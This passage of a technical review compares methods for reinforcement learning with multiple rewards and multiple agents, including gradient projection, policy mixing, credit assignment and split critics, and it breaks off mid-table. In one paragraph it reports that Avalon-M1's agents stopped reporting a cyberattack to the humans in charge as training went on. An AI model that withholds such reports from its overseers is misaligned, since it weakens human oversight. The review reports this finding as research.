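However, the total improves by 84 instead of 85, even though the step is slightly longer. Among very small steps of equal length, the one along the gradient of the summed rewards raises that sum the most. Yu and colleagues argue that conflicting gradients are harmful only when one gradient is also much larger than the other and the slope changes quickly along the step. The dominant task then gains less from an ordinary update than the gradients predict, and the other task loses more.

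Projection can also stop learning. If the formation gradient were (−1, 0), exactly opposite to the target gradient, both projections would be zero. At a narrow gap, where a fleet must choose between the target and its formation, it could then stay where it is. For two tasks under simplifying assumptions, Yu and colleagues proved that PCGrad converges either to the best total or to a point where the gradients are exactly opposed. They expect noise in the gradient estimates to prevent such deadlocks in practice.

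The guarantees are weaker with more rewards. *A Unified Framework for Gradient Aggregation in Multi-Objective Optimization* (2026) notes that with three or more objectives, PCGrad's final direction may still conflict with some of them. PCGrad corrects each gradient against the others one at a time, and a later correction can bring back a conflict that an earlier one removed. *Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning* (2021) notes that PCGrad works well only if the corrections are made in random order, which casts doubt on the idea that it simply removes the harmful part of each gradient.

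### Projection for robots and swarms

*Scalable Multi-Objective Robot Reinforcement Learning through Gradient Conflict Resolution* applies projection to single robots whose reward has many parts. Its method, GCR-PPO, uses a multi-head critic to calculate an advantage for each part. It subtracts each advantage's own mean, then divides all the advantages by the standard deviation of their sum, which preserves their relative sizes. PPO's clipped objective then gives one gradient per part, and GCR-PPO uses projection to resolve conflicts between these gradients.

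Unlike PCGrad, GCR-PPO gives some rewards priority. When a task reward conflicts with a penalty for unrealistic or wasteful movement, it changes only the penalty's gradient. If reaching the target had priority in the example above, t would stay at (10, 0) and f would become (0, 2). Their sum, (10, 2), raises the target return by 100 and lowers the formation return by 6. The formation return falls slightly more than under plain addition because this rule protects only the reward with priority.

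On 13 standard robot tasks, with ten random seeds each, GCR-PPO scored higher than ordinary PPO on ten. The average gain was 4.6%, measured as the difference between the two scores divided by their mean. Four of the gains and one of the losses were statistically significant. Gains were generally larger on tasks with more gradient conflict. A humanoid robot's score rose from 277 to 330, while a quadcopter, which had almost no conflict, gained 1%.

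They then added extra goals, such as keeping the hips at a certain height, to a running task (up to four) and a throwing task (up to six). These variants show which parts of the method matter.

| Method | Average change from PPO, standard tasks | Average change from PPO, tasks with extra goals |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-head critic without projection | +2.1% | −12.0% |
| Projection without priorities | +4.8% | −17.3% |
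| Projection with priorities (GCR-PPO) | +4.6% | +41.2% |

Splitting the critic was not enough, and on the harder tasks, treating all rewards equally was not enough either. GCR-PPO's average gain on these tasks combines 79.7% in running with only 2.6% in throwing, so the benefit depends heavily on the task.

In *Micro-Swarm Locomotion Optimization in Dynamic Flow using Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Berman and Gal (2026) used projection with several agents. They trained 16 simulated magnetic micro-robots to move upstream through a blood-filled tube 2 mm wide. The robots shared an actor and received separate rewards for progress, energy efficiency and smooth movement. A central critic had one head for each kind of reward.

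With PCGrad, the swarm made progress while keeping its energy score at about 0.64 and its smoothness score near the maximum of 1. When the researchers added the three gradients without correction, the energy and smoothness rewards collapsed. Both versions had the same critic, so separate value estimates were not enough here. But the progress reward included 10 points for reaching the end of the course, while the other rewards stayed between −1 and 1 per step. The comparison does not show whether rescaling the rewards would have prevented the collapse.

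Projection has also done worse than summing the rewards. In *One Policy, Many Styles*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a humanoid robot to walk in a given direction while a user adjusts its style, for example by asking for higher steps or less energy use. In one simulation framework, a policy trained on the sum of the rewards scored 0.76 on the walking task. PCGrad scored 0.39, and separate critics and clipped objectives without projection scored 0.41, so projection made little difference once the rewards had separate objectives.

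PCGrad did have an advantage in precision, since changing one style setting disturbed the other styles less than half as much as with summed rewards. In another framework, where the researchers did not test PCGrad, summed rewards and separate critics achieved nearly the same walking score. The large gap in the first framework may therefore depend on details of the task or the software.

These mixed results agree with earlier work outside robotics. *Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning* (2023) summarises several studies in which a weighted sum, with carefully chosen weights or standard regularisation, matched more complex ways of combining gradients.

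Khosrowshahli, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Potential of Multi-objective Optimization for Single-task Model Learning*, explain why a gradient conflict alone is not a reason to abandon the sum. Adding the gradients harms reward i only if

‖gᵢ‖² + Σⱼ gᵢ·gⱼ < 0

where the sum covers all the other rewards. In the drone example, this is 5 − 10 = −5 for formation. If the formation gradient were (−1, 4) instead, it would still conflict with the target gradient, but the result would be 17 − 10 = 7, and plain addition would improve both returns.

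They did find a large benefit in one reinforcement learning task, modifying molecules to meet three requirements for a drug. A policy trained on a single combined reward succeeded with 23.5% of the molecules, and one trained with separate gradients succeeded with 54.1%. Their method makes the gradients perpendicular and equal in length, so it corrects differences in scale as well as direction. They acknowledge that a weighted sum with the best possible weights might have done better than the one they tested.

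### Individual and collective rewards

When each agent has its own reward, a policy gradient that helps the group may harm the agent. Kim and Sycara (2025) address this with FCGrad in *Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games via Conflict-Aware Gradient Adjustment*. Each agent has one value network for its own return, which gives an individual gradient, and another for the average return of all agents, which gives a collective gradient.

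If the individual and collective gradients do not conflict, FCGrad takes their weighted average, with weight β on the collective gradient. If they conflict, it compares the agent's own expected return with the average expected return. It uses the individual gradient if the agent's own return is lower and the collective gradient if the average is lower, after removing the part of that gradient that conflicts with the other.

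Suppose the collective gradient is now (10, 0) and the gradient for a drone that is doing worse than the others is (−1, 2). PCGrad moves in the direction (8, 6), which improves both the average return and the drone's return. FCGrad gives up some collective progress so that the drone can catch up. It moves in the direction (0, 2), which improves the drone's return and leaves the average unchanged.

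Kim and Sycara prove that a sufficiently small update of this kind does not lower either return. Their proof treats both returns as functions of one agent's parameters, so when all agents learn at once, a change in another agent's policy can still lower them. They also prove that the two returns become equal if conflicts keep occurring as long as the returns differ, but acknowledge that this may not happen in practice.

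The FCGrad experiments used three games, with four random seeds. In one, two agents collected green and red coins. An agent earned 1 for taking any coin, but if the coin was the other agent's colour, the other agent lost 2. Since 15 out of 16 coins were green, the red agent earned very little when the total return was highest. In another game, Cleanup, apples grew only if some of the four agents spent time removing waste, which earned them nothing. In the third, Harvest, agents had to leave enough apples for more to grow.

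The table shows how unequal the agents' returns were, using the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all returns are the same.

| Method | Coins | Cleanup | Harvest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collective reward only | 0.474 | 0.558 | 0.182 |
| Individual reward only | 0.509 | 0.522 | 0.136 |
| Weighted sum of gradients | 0.048 | 0.266 | 0.146 |
| PCGrad | 0.039 | 0.469 | 0.101 |
| FCGrad | 0.010 | 0.223 | 0.093 |

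In Cleanup, agents trained with FCGrad also earned about as much on average as those trained on the collective reward. With the collective reward, one agent took most of the apples while another mainly cleaned.

PCGrad may have done poorly in Cleanup partly because it weights the two gradients equally. The weighted sum put 70% of the weight on the collective gradient, as did FCGrad when the gradients didn't conflict. A weighted sum with a well-chosen weight achieved most of FCGrad's improvement in fairness in the coin game and Cleanup, but not in Harvest.

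Designers also don't always want equal returns. In the coin game, equalizing returns requires the green agent to give up coins, and the total return falls. If one drone in a fleet has a longer route or a headwind, making its return match the others' could slow the whole mission.

### Mixing policies instead of rewards

Liang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) take separation further in *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies*. They argue that reward weights control trade-offs unreliably because rewards differ in scale, and that rewards competing within one update produce a compromise that serves none of them well. They include GDPO in this criticism because it still adds the normalised advantages before updating the policy.

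Their method for language models, PRISM, trains one positive policy for each reward and one negative policy that learns what bad answers look like under any of the rewards. To choose the next token, PRISM combines the policies' logits, which are the scores a model gives to each possible token before converting them to probabilities:

z = α₁z₁ + α₂z₂ + … − γz⁻

Here z₁ and z₂ come from the positive policies and z⁻ comes from the negative one. Suppose the accuracy, format and negative policies give one token logits of 2, 0 and 0, and another token logits of 0, 1 and 2. With weights of 0.6, 0.6 and 0.2, the combined scores are 1.2 and 0.2, so the first token is more likely. A user can change the weights after training, which is impossible with a single policy trained on a fixed sum.

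On science questions, an answer counted only if it was correct and in the required format. DeepSeek-R1-1.5B scored 68.5% on ScienceQA with PRISM and 58.0% with GDPO. On GPQA, a harder test, it scored 28.3% with PRISM, against 9.6% with the best alternative. For the larger Qwen2.5-3B, the gains over the best alternatives were only 0.1 and 1.1 percentage points.

One of the headline gains also appears to contain an error. The reported overall score for Qwen2.5-1.5B is 71.3, 8 points above GDPO, but one of the averages used to compute it does not match the individual results. Calculating that average as for the other methods gives an overall score of about 65.9, a gain of 2.6 points.

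A more direct test of separate policies used a benchmark where models call software tools. Replacing the separate positive policies with a shared one reduced accuracy by 0.9 or 1.8 points, depending on the measure, and correct formatting by 1.2 points. These effects are small, but the policies were only partly separate. They all use the same language model and differ only in a short learned prefix. Each positive policy's updates also change the shared model, so the rewards can still interfere with each other there.

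Mixing policies would be harder for drones. Adding logits is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, which works well when the policies can agree on one of several options. Suppose a drone is flying towards a tree, and one policy steers left while another steers right, each with a normal distribution of the same width. Multiplying these distributions with equal weights gives a distribution centred on flying straight at the tree.

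### The cost of separation and the choice of priorities

IRAT trains two actors and two critics for every agent, although only the team actor is needed after training. PRISM still needs all its policies once deployed, so its memory and computation grow with the number of rewards. It can run the policies in parallel to limit the delay, but a small drone may not have the hardware for that.

Gradient correction keeps one actor but needs a separate gradient for each reward. GCR-PPO increased training time by up to 54%, and almost all of the increase came from resolving conflicts. In the comparisons by Khosrowshahli and colleagues, the overhead ranged from 2% to 64%. The number of gradient pairs to check also grows quickly with the number of rewards. If MCPO treated each drone's reward as a separate objective, there would be 45 pairs for ten drones and 1,225 for fifty.

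These methods also replace reward weights with other settings, which varied by game. IRAT's rising penalty went from 0 to 1 over 2 million steps in the predator-prey game, but only from 0 to 0.005 over 10 million steps in football. IRAT also used different schedules in the two games for the falling penalty and for the range within which the two policies could differ. Kim and Sycara set FCGrad's β to 0.5, 0.7 and 0.8 in their three games.

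The designer must also decide which reward should give way. IRAT favours the team reward, and FCGrad favours whichever return is lower. *ORPG* (2026), a method for language models, keeps a separate clipped objective for each reward but resolves conflicts by task priority. PCGrad treats all objectives alike, and it performed badly on the robot tasks with extra goals.

GCR-PPO distinguishes task rewards from penalties that regulate movement, and how a designer classifies each term could affect the safety of a drone fleet. If the designer put the collision penalty in the second group because it is a penalty, the algorithm would trim its gradient whenever it conflicted with reaching the target. The drones could then learn to take more risks than they would if the rewards were simply summed.

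## The case for one team reward, with or without credit assignment

Separate critics, rescaling, separate policies and gradient projection all assume that the agents have several rewards. Some researchers would rather give the whole team a single reward for what it achieves together. No drone in a fleet then has a reward of its own that could pull learning away from the team's goal, and a drone that waits for another to pass shares in the benefit. Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues (2017) point out in *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients* that individual rewards often fail to make agents accept a loss for the good of the team.

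A team reward removes the imbalance between agents, but not the imbalance between goals, such as reaching the target and holding formation. It also doesn't solve the credit assignment problem.

Credit assignment methods, like MCPO's separate critics, can give each drone its own advantage. But MCPO starts from a separate reward for each drone, while a credit assignment method starts from one reward for the whole fleet and estimates how much each drone's action changed it.

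### Comparing an action with its alternatives

Suppose agents A and B are close to some prey and agent C is too far away to affect the hunt. Each agent can attack or wait. The team earns 10 if A and B attack together, loses 1 if only one of them attacks, and gets 0 if neither does. Each attacks 20% of the time, so the average reward is 0.08. In one episode, A attacks alone and the team loses 1. With a shared advantage, all three agents, including C, get −1.08.

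Difference rewards, which Amato traces to work by Wolpert and Tumer in 2001, compare the team's result with what it would have been if one agent had acted otherwise:

Dᵢ = r(s, a) − r(s, (a₋ᵢ, cᵢ))

Here a₋ᵢ is the other agents' actions, held fixed, and cᵢ is a default action that replaces agent i's own. The designer must choose this default, and the choice affects each agent's reward. If the default is waiting, A gets −1, because the team would have lost nothing had A waited too. If the default is attacking, A gets 0 and B gets −11, because the team would have earned 10 had B joined in.

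The environment must also provide rewards for actions that no agent took. In a simulator, this requires an extra simulation for each agent.

Foerster and colleagues' method, COMA, needs neither a default action nor extra simulations. It trains one central critic to estimate the team's return from the state and everyone's actions, and compares the action an agent took with the average over the actions it might have taken:

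Aᵢ = Q(s, a) − Σ_b πᵢ(b|oᵢ) Q(s, (a₋ᵢ, b))

If the hunt lasts a single step and the critic is accurate, Q equals the reward. Given that A attacked, B's baseline is 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × (−1) = 1.2, so B's advantage for waiting is −1 − 1.2 = −2.2.

| Signal after A attacks alone | A (attacked) | B (waited) | C (far away) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared advantage | −1.08 | −1.08 | −1.08 |
| Difference reward, default is waiting | −1 | 0 | 0 |
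| Difference reward, default is attacking | 0 | −11 | 0 |
| COMA | −0.8 | −2.2 | 0 |

Difference rewards don't have to add up to the team's reward. When A and B attack together, the team earns 10, but each agent's difference reward is 11 if waiting is the default action.

COMA's critic takes the other agents' actions as input and outputs one value for each action of the agent in question. For ten drones with five choices each, it needs five outputs instead of almost ten million. In small battles in the video game StarCraft, COMA did significantly better on average than other multi-agent actor-critic methods, and its best agents were competitive with central controllers that had access to the full state.

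The four signals in the table differ, but in this one-step game they lead to the same update on average because each differs from the team's reward only by an amount that doesn't depend on the agent's own action. Under all of them, attacking is worth 11 more than waiting if the partner attacks and 1 less if the partner waits. Credit assignment reduces the noise in the updates without changing their average direction.

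It therefore can't stop a team from learning a poor outcome. Attacking is better on average only if the partner attacks more than one time in twelve. If the partner attacks 20% of the time, attacking is better by 0.2 × 11 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.4, and both agents learn to attack. If the partner attacks only 5% of the time, attacking is worse by 0.4 on average, and both learn to wait even though they could earn 10 together.

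*Difference Rewards Policy Gradients* (Castellini, Devlin and colleagues, 2020) criticizes COMA's reliance on a learned Q-function, because a critic's training targets depend partly on its own changing estimates. A network that predicts only the immediate reward has a fixed target. The paper's method, Dr.Reinforce, takes the reward at each step, subtracts the average reward over the agent's possible actions, and sums the differences. The paper reports that Dr.Reinforce can significantly outperform other policy gradient methods, particularly with more agents.

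They also offer a proof that the subtraction leaves the average gradient unchanged. The proof works for a single decision, but over several steps it doesn't account for how an agent's action influences the later states in which the method makes its comparisons. Suppose a drone flies to a place where the team will earn 10 at the next step whatever the drone does then. Its difference reward at that step is zero, so it gets no credit for having gone there. COMA doesn't have this problem, because it subtracts a baseline once, from a Q-value that already includes future rewards.

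### Critics built from each agent's value

A factored critic builds the team's value out of a value for each agent. DOP, a method from 2020, uses a weighted sum:

Q_tot(s, a) = w₁(s)Q₁(s, a₁) + … + w_N(s)Q_N(s, a_N) + b(s)

The weights are positive, and networks learn them along with b(s). Training fits the total to the team's return, so no agent needs its own reward. Each actor then learns from its own term:

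∇J = E[Σᵢ wᵢ(s) ∇log πᵢ(aᵢ|oᵢ) Qᵢ(s, aᵢ)]

Wang, Deng and Ren (2025) explain in *Multi-Agent Cross-Entropy Method with Monotonic Nonlinear Critic Decomposition* that when all actors learn from Q_tot, one agent's bad action lowers the total and discourages good actions by the others. DOP is attractive because agent i's term in its gradient doesn't include other agents' actions.

But a sum can't represent an action whose value depends on what another agent does. In the hunting example, the values for "both attack" and "neither attacks" would have to add up to the same total as the values for the two lone attacks, but the totals are 10 and −2. If all four combinations are equally common in the data, the best-fitting sum gives 7 for a joint attack, 2 for a lone attack and −3 for waiting together, so a lone attack looks like a gain. If the data come from the agents' current policies, such errors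 cancel in the average update. DOP also learns from data recorded under older policies, where the errors may not cancel.

QMIX, another well-known method, replaces the sum with a neural network constrained to be monotonic, meaning that raising any agent's value never lowers the team's. The best joint action then consists of each agent's own best action, so agents can choose separately. A monotonic critic can represent a task where the team earns 10 for a joint attack and 0 otherwise, which a sum can't. It still can't represent a penalty for attacking alone, because attacking is then A's better choice if B attacks and its worse choice if B waits, and a monotonic critic has to rank A's actions in the same order in both cases.

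In November 2025, Wang, Deng and Ren proposed MCEM-NCD, a way to use a monotonic critic without exposing each agent to the others' mistakes. It samples joint actions from the current policies, scores each with Q_tot, and makes only the best ones more likely. It keeps the top 20% of ten samples when actions are discrete, and the top 10% of twenty when they are continuous. A joint action spoiled by one agent's mistake is usually not among those kept, so the other agents are not pushed away from what they did well.

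They compared it with six other methods on nine StarCraft battles, and it had the highest or joint-highest median win rate in every battle. It also did best in a predator-prey task with three, six or nine predators. Each experiment used only three random seeds. Replacing the monotonic critic with a weighted sum made little difference in easier tasks but hurt performance in two of the hardest battles and in the predator-prey task with nine predators.

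MCEM-NCD removes the limits of the weighted sum, but its critic is still monotonic. The predator-prey task gives a reward of 10 for a joint capture and −1 for a lone one, a pattern that a monotonic critic can't represent exactly. Selecting the best joint actions may compensate, since a few lucky joint captures can outweigh many failures. That works only if the agents sometimes try a joint capture and the critic ranks it above waiting.

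### Dropping rewards that an agent cannot affect

Partial reward decoupling keeps the team's total reward as the goal but uses individual rewards, where they exist, to reduce noise. Freed, Kapoor and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Cooperative Multi-Agent Policies with Partial Reward Decoupling*, give the example of a car factory where one robot puts wheels on a conveyor belt, another adds car bodies, and a third assembles them. The first two robots don't affect each other's rewards, so neither needs to learn from the other's. Both affect the third robot's reward, so they must take it into account.

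Agent i's relevant set Rᵢ contains the agents whose future rewards its current action can change. The policy gradient for agent i becomes

∇ᵢJ = E[∇log πᵢ(aᵢ|s) Σⱼ (Qⱼ − bᵢⱼ)]

where the sum covers only the agents j in Rᵢ. Qⱼ is agent j's expected return and bᵢⱼ is a baseline that doesn't depend on agent i's action.

Leaving out agent j's reward is safe if, given the state and the other agents' actions, agent i's action doesn't affect j's expected future reward. Qⱼ then doesn't depend on i's action, so it can be subtracted as its own baseline, which leaves zero. The condition covers all future steps, so if a drone's turn now will block another drone ten steps later, the other drone's reward has to stay in. MCPO leaves out every other drone's advantage without checking this condition.

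In practice, the algorithm has to learn which agents affect which others. Freed and colleagues use a critic with an attention mechanism, which weights each agent when predicting another agent's return. If agent i's weight in predicting agent j's return is below a threshold, the algorithm drops agent j's reward from agent i's update. The threshold rises from zero to 0.01 over 15,000 episodes, which gives the critic time to learn. However, the proof assumes that the relevant set is correct, and a low weight shows only that the critic has relied little on an agent so far, so the algorithm could miss a rare but serious interaction. The weights also add up to one, so in a team of more than a hundred agents, equal weights would all fall below the final threshold.

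Researchers compared partial reward decoupling with full sharing, where agents learned from everyone's rewards, with agents that learned only from their own rewards, and with COMA, using five random seeds. In one task, 30 agents worked in pairs, and each earned rewards only when its partner got closer to a goal. Agents that learned only from their own rewards made no significant progress. Partial reward decoupling learned faster than full sharing and reached a higher reward. COMA learned faster still but was unstable. Late in training, the variance of the gradient was more than ten times lower with decoupling than with full sharing when measured with the same networks.

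Decoupling helped more when it could drop more rewards. It was only slightly better than full sharing in a task where eight agents crossed a square and a collision penalized every agent except the two that collided. The gap was much larger with three teams of eight, where a collision between teammates penalized only the rest of their team.

### Giving every agent the same credit

A simpler option is to give every agent the same advantage and let the noise average out. In 2020, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues found that StarCraft agents trained separately with PPO on the team reward could match methods designed for credit assignment. The MAPPO paper later reported similar results.

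More recent tests support this, with a qualification. *Generalized Per-Agent Advantage Estimation for Multi-Agent Policy Optimization* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2026) compared several methods on six StarCraft-like battles and six tasks in which agents control a robot's joints. MAPPO, which uses a shared advantage, beat COMA on all twelve. Its average win rate in the battles was 46.6%, compared with 39.2% for QMIX and 30.6% for COMA.

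COMA's weakness seems to be its value estimates, not its use of individual credit. In a battle with three agents, the researchers made one agent stop at random 5% of the time. COMA gave that agent a slightly lower advantage than its teammates. A shared advantage can't distinguish between agents this way, yet COMA won only 41% of battles, versus 54% with a shared advantage. COMA relies on its critic's estimate after a single step, while MAPPO combines the rewards from many steps.

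Kim and colleagues' method, GPAE, combines individual credit with estimates over many steps. It beat MAPPO on all twelve tasks and won 51.9% of the battles on average. When it also reused older recordings, the average rose to 89.2%, but much of that increase came from the extra data, so the gain from individual credit is real but much smaller than the 89.2% suggests. On one of the hardest battles, GPAE won 6.1% of the time without reuse and 74.9% with reuse, even without correcting for the age of the recordings.

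Credit assignment may also matter little in small teams. Lee, Ganapathi Subramanian and Crowley (2021), in *Investigation of Independent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Multi-Agent Environments*, trained two players of the video game Space Invaders either on their own scores or on the sum of both scores. The choice made little difference, whether or not the players had a central critic. However, the players' ships can pass through each other, so the players don't need to coordinate to do well.

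The strongest recent case for leaving the reward undivided comes from language models. *Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026) trained a 120-billion-parameter model to work as an organisation. One copy acts as chief executive and can hire up to eight specialists, which are copies of the same model with different instructions. They share files and communicate through a message board. The tasks include building software, trading and scientific research.

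For each task, sixteen organisations make separate attempts, and the algorithm compares their total rewards, much as GRPO does. Each organisation's resulting advantage applies to every token its agents wrote, whether or not the token helped, because the method does not estimate individual contributions. A time limit, which rose from two hours to just over five during training, gives the agents a reason to work in parallel.

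Training for 200 steps in 147 environments raised the average score on 16 new benchmarks from 46.3% to 51.8%. An organisation with eight specialists beat a single copy of the trained model on 12 of these benchmarks, and its average across all 16 was 3.6 percentage points higher. It scored 39.0% on a test of advanced mathematical proofs, compared with 23.8% for the single copy, but did worse on some programming tests. When a single agent had to write as much text as the whole organisation, it achieved about four fifths of the gain but took about three times as long.

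The agents also learned to divide their work. The share of organisations in which one agent reviewed another's work rose from 40% to 67%, and specialists increasingly planned to help their teammates. Part of the teamwork came from other incentives, since organisations were penalised for hiring fewer specialists than their budget allowed.

Avalon-M1 shows that a team of up to nine can learn useful cooperation without individual credit. Zarov and colleagues didn't train a version with individual credit, so the result doesn't rule out that it would help. They also needed a lot of data to average out the noise. Each update used 200 to 900 groups of sixteen attempts, or 3,200 to 14,400 attempts. The researchers are unsure whether the approach would work with hundreds of agents.

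A single team reward can also leave out behavior that matters. In one safety test, other agents pressed the model to join a cyberattack. It never took part, but the share of runs in which an agent reported the attack to the humans in charge fell from 77% early in training to zero by the end. Zarov and colleagues suspect this happened because training never rewarded reporting, but they didn't test that explanation.

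### When the team's result comes too late

Zarov and colleagues favoured tasks in which unfinished work, such as software that passes half its tests, still earns some reward. Many team tasks offer no partial reward. Neither Khadka and colleagues' rovers nor the agents in two of IRAT's games learned anything useful from a rare team reward.

The usual StarCraft benchmark gives the team frequent rewards during a battle. Bui and colleagues removed these and gave the team only +1 for a win or −1 for a loss at the end. With five random seeds and 10 million steps of training, MAPPO won no battles in four of nine scenarios.

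Their method, IMAP, first turns the final results into a reward for every step. It takes pairs of completed episodes in which one had a better result than the other, and trains a model to give the better episode a higher score. Each agent i has two learned functions in this model, qᵢ and vᵢ, which produce a reward at each step:

rᵢ = qᵢ(oᵢ, aᵢ) − γvᵢ(oᵢ′)

where oᵢ′ is the agent's next observation. The team's reward is a weighted average of these, R = Σᵢ αᵢrᵢ, and an episode's score is the discounted sum of R. A central critic learns from R, while each actor's advantage uses its own rᵢ.

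The researchers also tested two simpler versions, which help show where the improvement comes from. One predicts the team's reward directly, without a separate part for each agent. The other uses IMAP's reward model but gives every agent the same advantage. The table shows win rates for the battles and total rewards for two simulated robots, Hopper and HalfCheetah, whose joints are separate agents.

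| Task | MAPPO, final result only | Directly learned team reward | IMAP's rewards, shared advantage | IMAP's rewards, individual advantages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protoss, 5 against 5 | 0.0% | 27.0% | 43.5% | 44.0% |
| Protoss, 10 against 10 | 0.0% | 21.4% | 31.7% | 33.6% |
| Terran, 10 against 11 | 0.0% | 14.7% | 17.5% | 19.7% |
| Zerg, 5 against 5 | 18.5% | 25.8% | 38.5% | 42.1% |
| Hopper | 189 | 296 | 296 | 361 |
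| HalfCheetah | 1,824 | 2,479 | 3,329 | 3,854 |

In the battles, most of the improvement came from spreading the reward over time. Giving each agent its own advantage added between 0.5 and 3.7 percentage points across the nine scenarios. Individual advantages mattered more for the robots, and in Hopper they accounted for all of the gain over the directly learned reward. So when a team reward fails because it arrives too late, spreading it over time may matter more than dividing it among the agents.

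IMAP's team reward is a weighted sum of terms that each depend on one agent's action, so within a single step it can't represent the penalty for attacking alone any better than DOP can. An agent's advantage also doesn't fully reflect the effect its action can have on its teammates' later rewards. Because IMAP learns from pairs of episodes with different results, it can't start learning in a win-or-lose task until the team has won at least once.

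## Whether splitting the critic changes what is learned

If an algorithm trains a critic for each reward and then adds their advantages, it gets the same number one accurate critic would give. Splitting the critic changes what agents learn only if the separate critics make different errors, or if the algorithm does something other than add the advantages.

### Why the advantages add up

Suppose an agent receives two rewards, r¹ and r², at every step. The return from their total is

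G = Σₜ γᵗ(r¹ₜ + r²ₜ) = Σₜ γᵗr¹ₜ + Σₜ γᵗr²ₜ = G¹ + G²

The average of a sum is the sum of the averages, even when the two rewards are correlated or conflict. Expected returns therefore add as well, and V(s) = V¹(s) + V²(s). Putting this into the one-step advantage gives

A = r¹ + r² + γ[V¹(s′) + V²(s′)] − [V¹(s) + V²(s)] = A¹ + A²

The policy gradient multiplies ∇ log π(a|s) by the advantage, so it splits in the same way:

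E[∇ log π(a|s) A] = E[∇ log π(a|s) A¹] + E[∇ log π(a|s) A²]

The advantages agree at every recorded step and not just on average, so splitting the critic doesn't reduce the noise in the updates either.

*Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* proves the same result for Q-values, and its proof also covers rewards with fixed weights. The result requires that the critics be exact, share a single discount factor, and all predict the returns of the policy that the agents actually follow. Russell and Zimdars's Q-learning subagents violated the last condition.

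In the earlier example, a fleet earned 10 for reaching its target and 1 for holding formation, each half of the time. Separate critics would predict 5 and 0.5, and a single critic would predict their sum, 5.5.

| Outcome | Target advantage | Formation advantage | Sum | Single critic's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misses target, breaks formation | −5 | −0.5 | −5.5 | −5.5 |
| Misses target, holds formation | −5 | +0.5 | −4.5 | −4.5 |
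| Reaches target, breaks formation | +5 | −0.5 | +4.5 | +4.5 |
| Reaches target, holds formation | +5 | +0.5 | +5.5 | +5.5 |

A flight that reaches the target out of formation still has an advantage of +4.5. The target reward dominates exactly as it did with one critic, so the update reinforces the actions that broke formation.

Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, compared the two designs on Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which points are rare. Their agent earned the game's points plus a bonus for reaching unfamiliar situations. One version had a single value output for the total, and the other had an output for each reward and added the two predictions. Both used PPO with a discount factor of 0.99. The researchers expected two outputs to work better, partly because the bonus for a given situation shrinks as the agent gets used to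 it, while the game's points stay the same. But the single output did slightly better. Although the experiment involved only one agent, it is a fair test of splitting because the algorithm added the predictions back together.

### Errors in learned critics

Separate critics can add up exactly to a single critic trained on the total reward, even though real critics' estimates are inexact. If each critic is a table with one entry per state, every update is linear in the reward and the current entries. Two tables that start at zero and learn from r¹ and r² at the same rate will therefore always add up to a single table that learns from r¹ + r². The same is true of critics that compute a weighted sum of fixed features. Neural networks differ because training also changes their features, and the features that help predict one reward may not be the ones a network learns for the total.

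Better predictions could help coordination, because a single critic learns little about the spacing between drones at first. However, the summed advantages still include the target critic's errors. Even if the formation critic were perfect, an overestimate of 1 in the target critic's predicted return after the fleet breaks formation would almost cancel the formation reward. The actor benefits fully only if the target critic also becomes more accurate.

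Splitting the critic can also make predictions worse, as the soft actor-critic experiments in *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* showed. One problem arose with Ant, a simulated walking robot whose episodes rarely end early. When they did, the critic made large prediction errors, and the gradients of its outputs then conflicted severely. A version that did not correct for such conflicts did worse than every other method.

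With the correction, the split version did significantly better than ordinary soft actor-critic at making a two-legged robot walk over obstacles. The researchers suggest that predicting several returns may have taught the network's shared layers more useful features, but they make no strong claim about when to expect this.

### Scale, time and clipping

Separate advantages are more useful when an algorithm changes them before adding them together, for instance by normalising each one. But rescaling doesn't always need separate critics. Burda and colleagues divide the exploration bonus by a running estimate of the standard deviation of its returns before the critic learns from it, which would also work with a single critic. An algorithm needs a critic for each reward only if it normalises the advantages themselves.

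Separate critics also let each reward have its own discount factor. A reward of 10 that is a hundred steps away adds about 9 to the current return if γ is 0.999, but only 0.06 if γ is 0.95. A designer could therefore give a late team reward a higher discount factor than the frequent individual rewards, so that the team reward has more influence early in a flight. A single critic can't provide the one-step advantage in this case, because its forecast for the next state doesn't separate the parts that need different discount factors.

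Burda and colleagues found that a higher discount factor for the game's points improved performance, while a higher one for the exploration bonus reduced exploration. They also let the bonus's return continue into the next game, while the return from points still stopped when the game ended. The agent then explored more rooms but earned about the same score. Changes like these could help coordination, but they also change what the agents maximise, so any benefit may come from the new objective rather than from better learning of the old one.

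An algorithm can also calculate a separate gradient from each advantage. These gradients add up to the usual one unless the algorithm alters them first, as gradient projection does. PPO's clipping can also alter them. Suppose the clipping range is 0.2, an action has an advantage of +5 for the target and −0.5 for formation, and earlier updates have already made the action 1.25 times as likely. With a single advantage of +4.5, clipping removes the action's gradient. If each advantage has its own clipped objective, clipping removes only the target's gradient, and the formation's gradient makes the action less likely until it is back to 1.2 times as likely, when the target's gradient returns. Separate clipping can therefore correct an overshoot but doesn't reverse the target's dominance.

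### Which drone learns from which advantage

MCPO applies each drone's advantage only to that drone's actions instead of adding the advantages together. This choice, called advantage routing, changes the update even if every critic is exact.

The policy gradient for the fleet's total return would also apply the other drones' advantages to each drone's actions, but MCPO drops those terms. Alon and Zhou write that one could expect a single critic to learn the total reward effectively. They attribute its poor results to the actor, which can't trace a change in the total back to one reward. Their explanation supports separate critics as a way to route rewards to actions rather than as a way to make predictions more accurate.

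Routing helps when the drones don't affect each other. Suppose two drones work in separate areas, and each action is worth +1 or −1 to the drone that takes it. When drone 1 acts well, the summed advantage is 2 if drone 2 also acts well and 0 if it doesn't. The average is 1 if drone 2 acts well half the time. MCPO gives drone 1 an advantage of 1 every time, so it removes noise without changing the average update.

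Now suppose drones A and B meet at a narrow gap. If A goes first, it earns 5, but B has to brake hard and earns 2. If A waits, it earns 4 and B earns 5. At first, A waits half the time, so the critics predict 4.5 for A and 3.5 for B.

| Drone A's action | A's advantage | B's advantage | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
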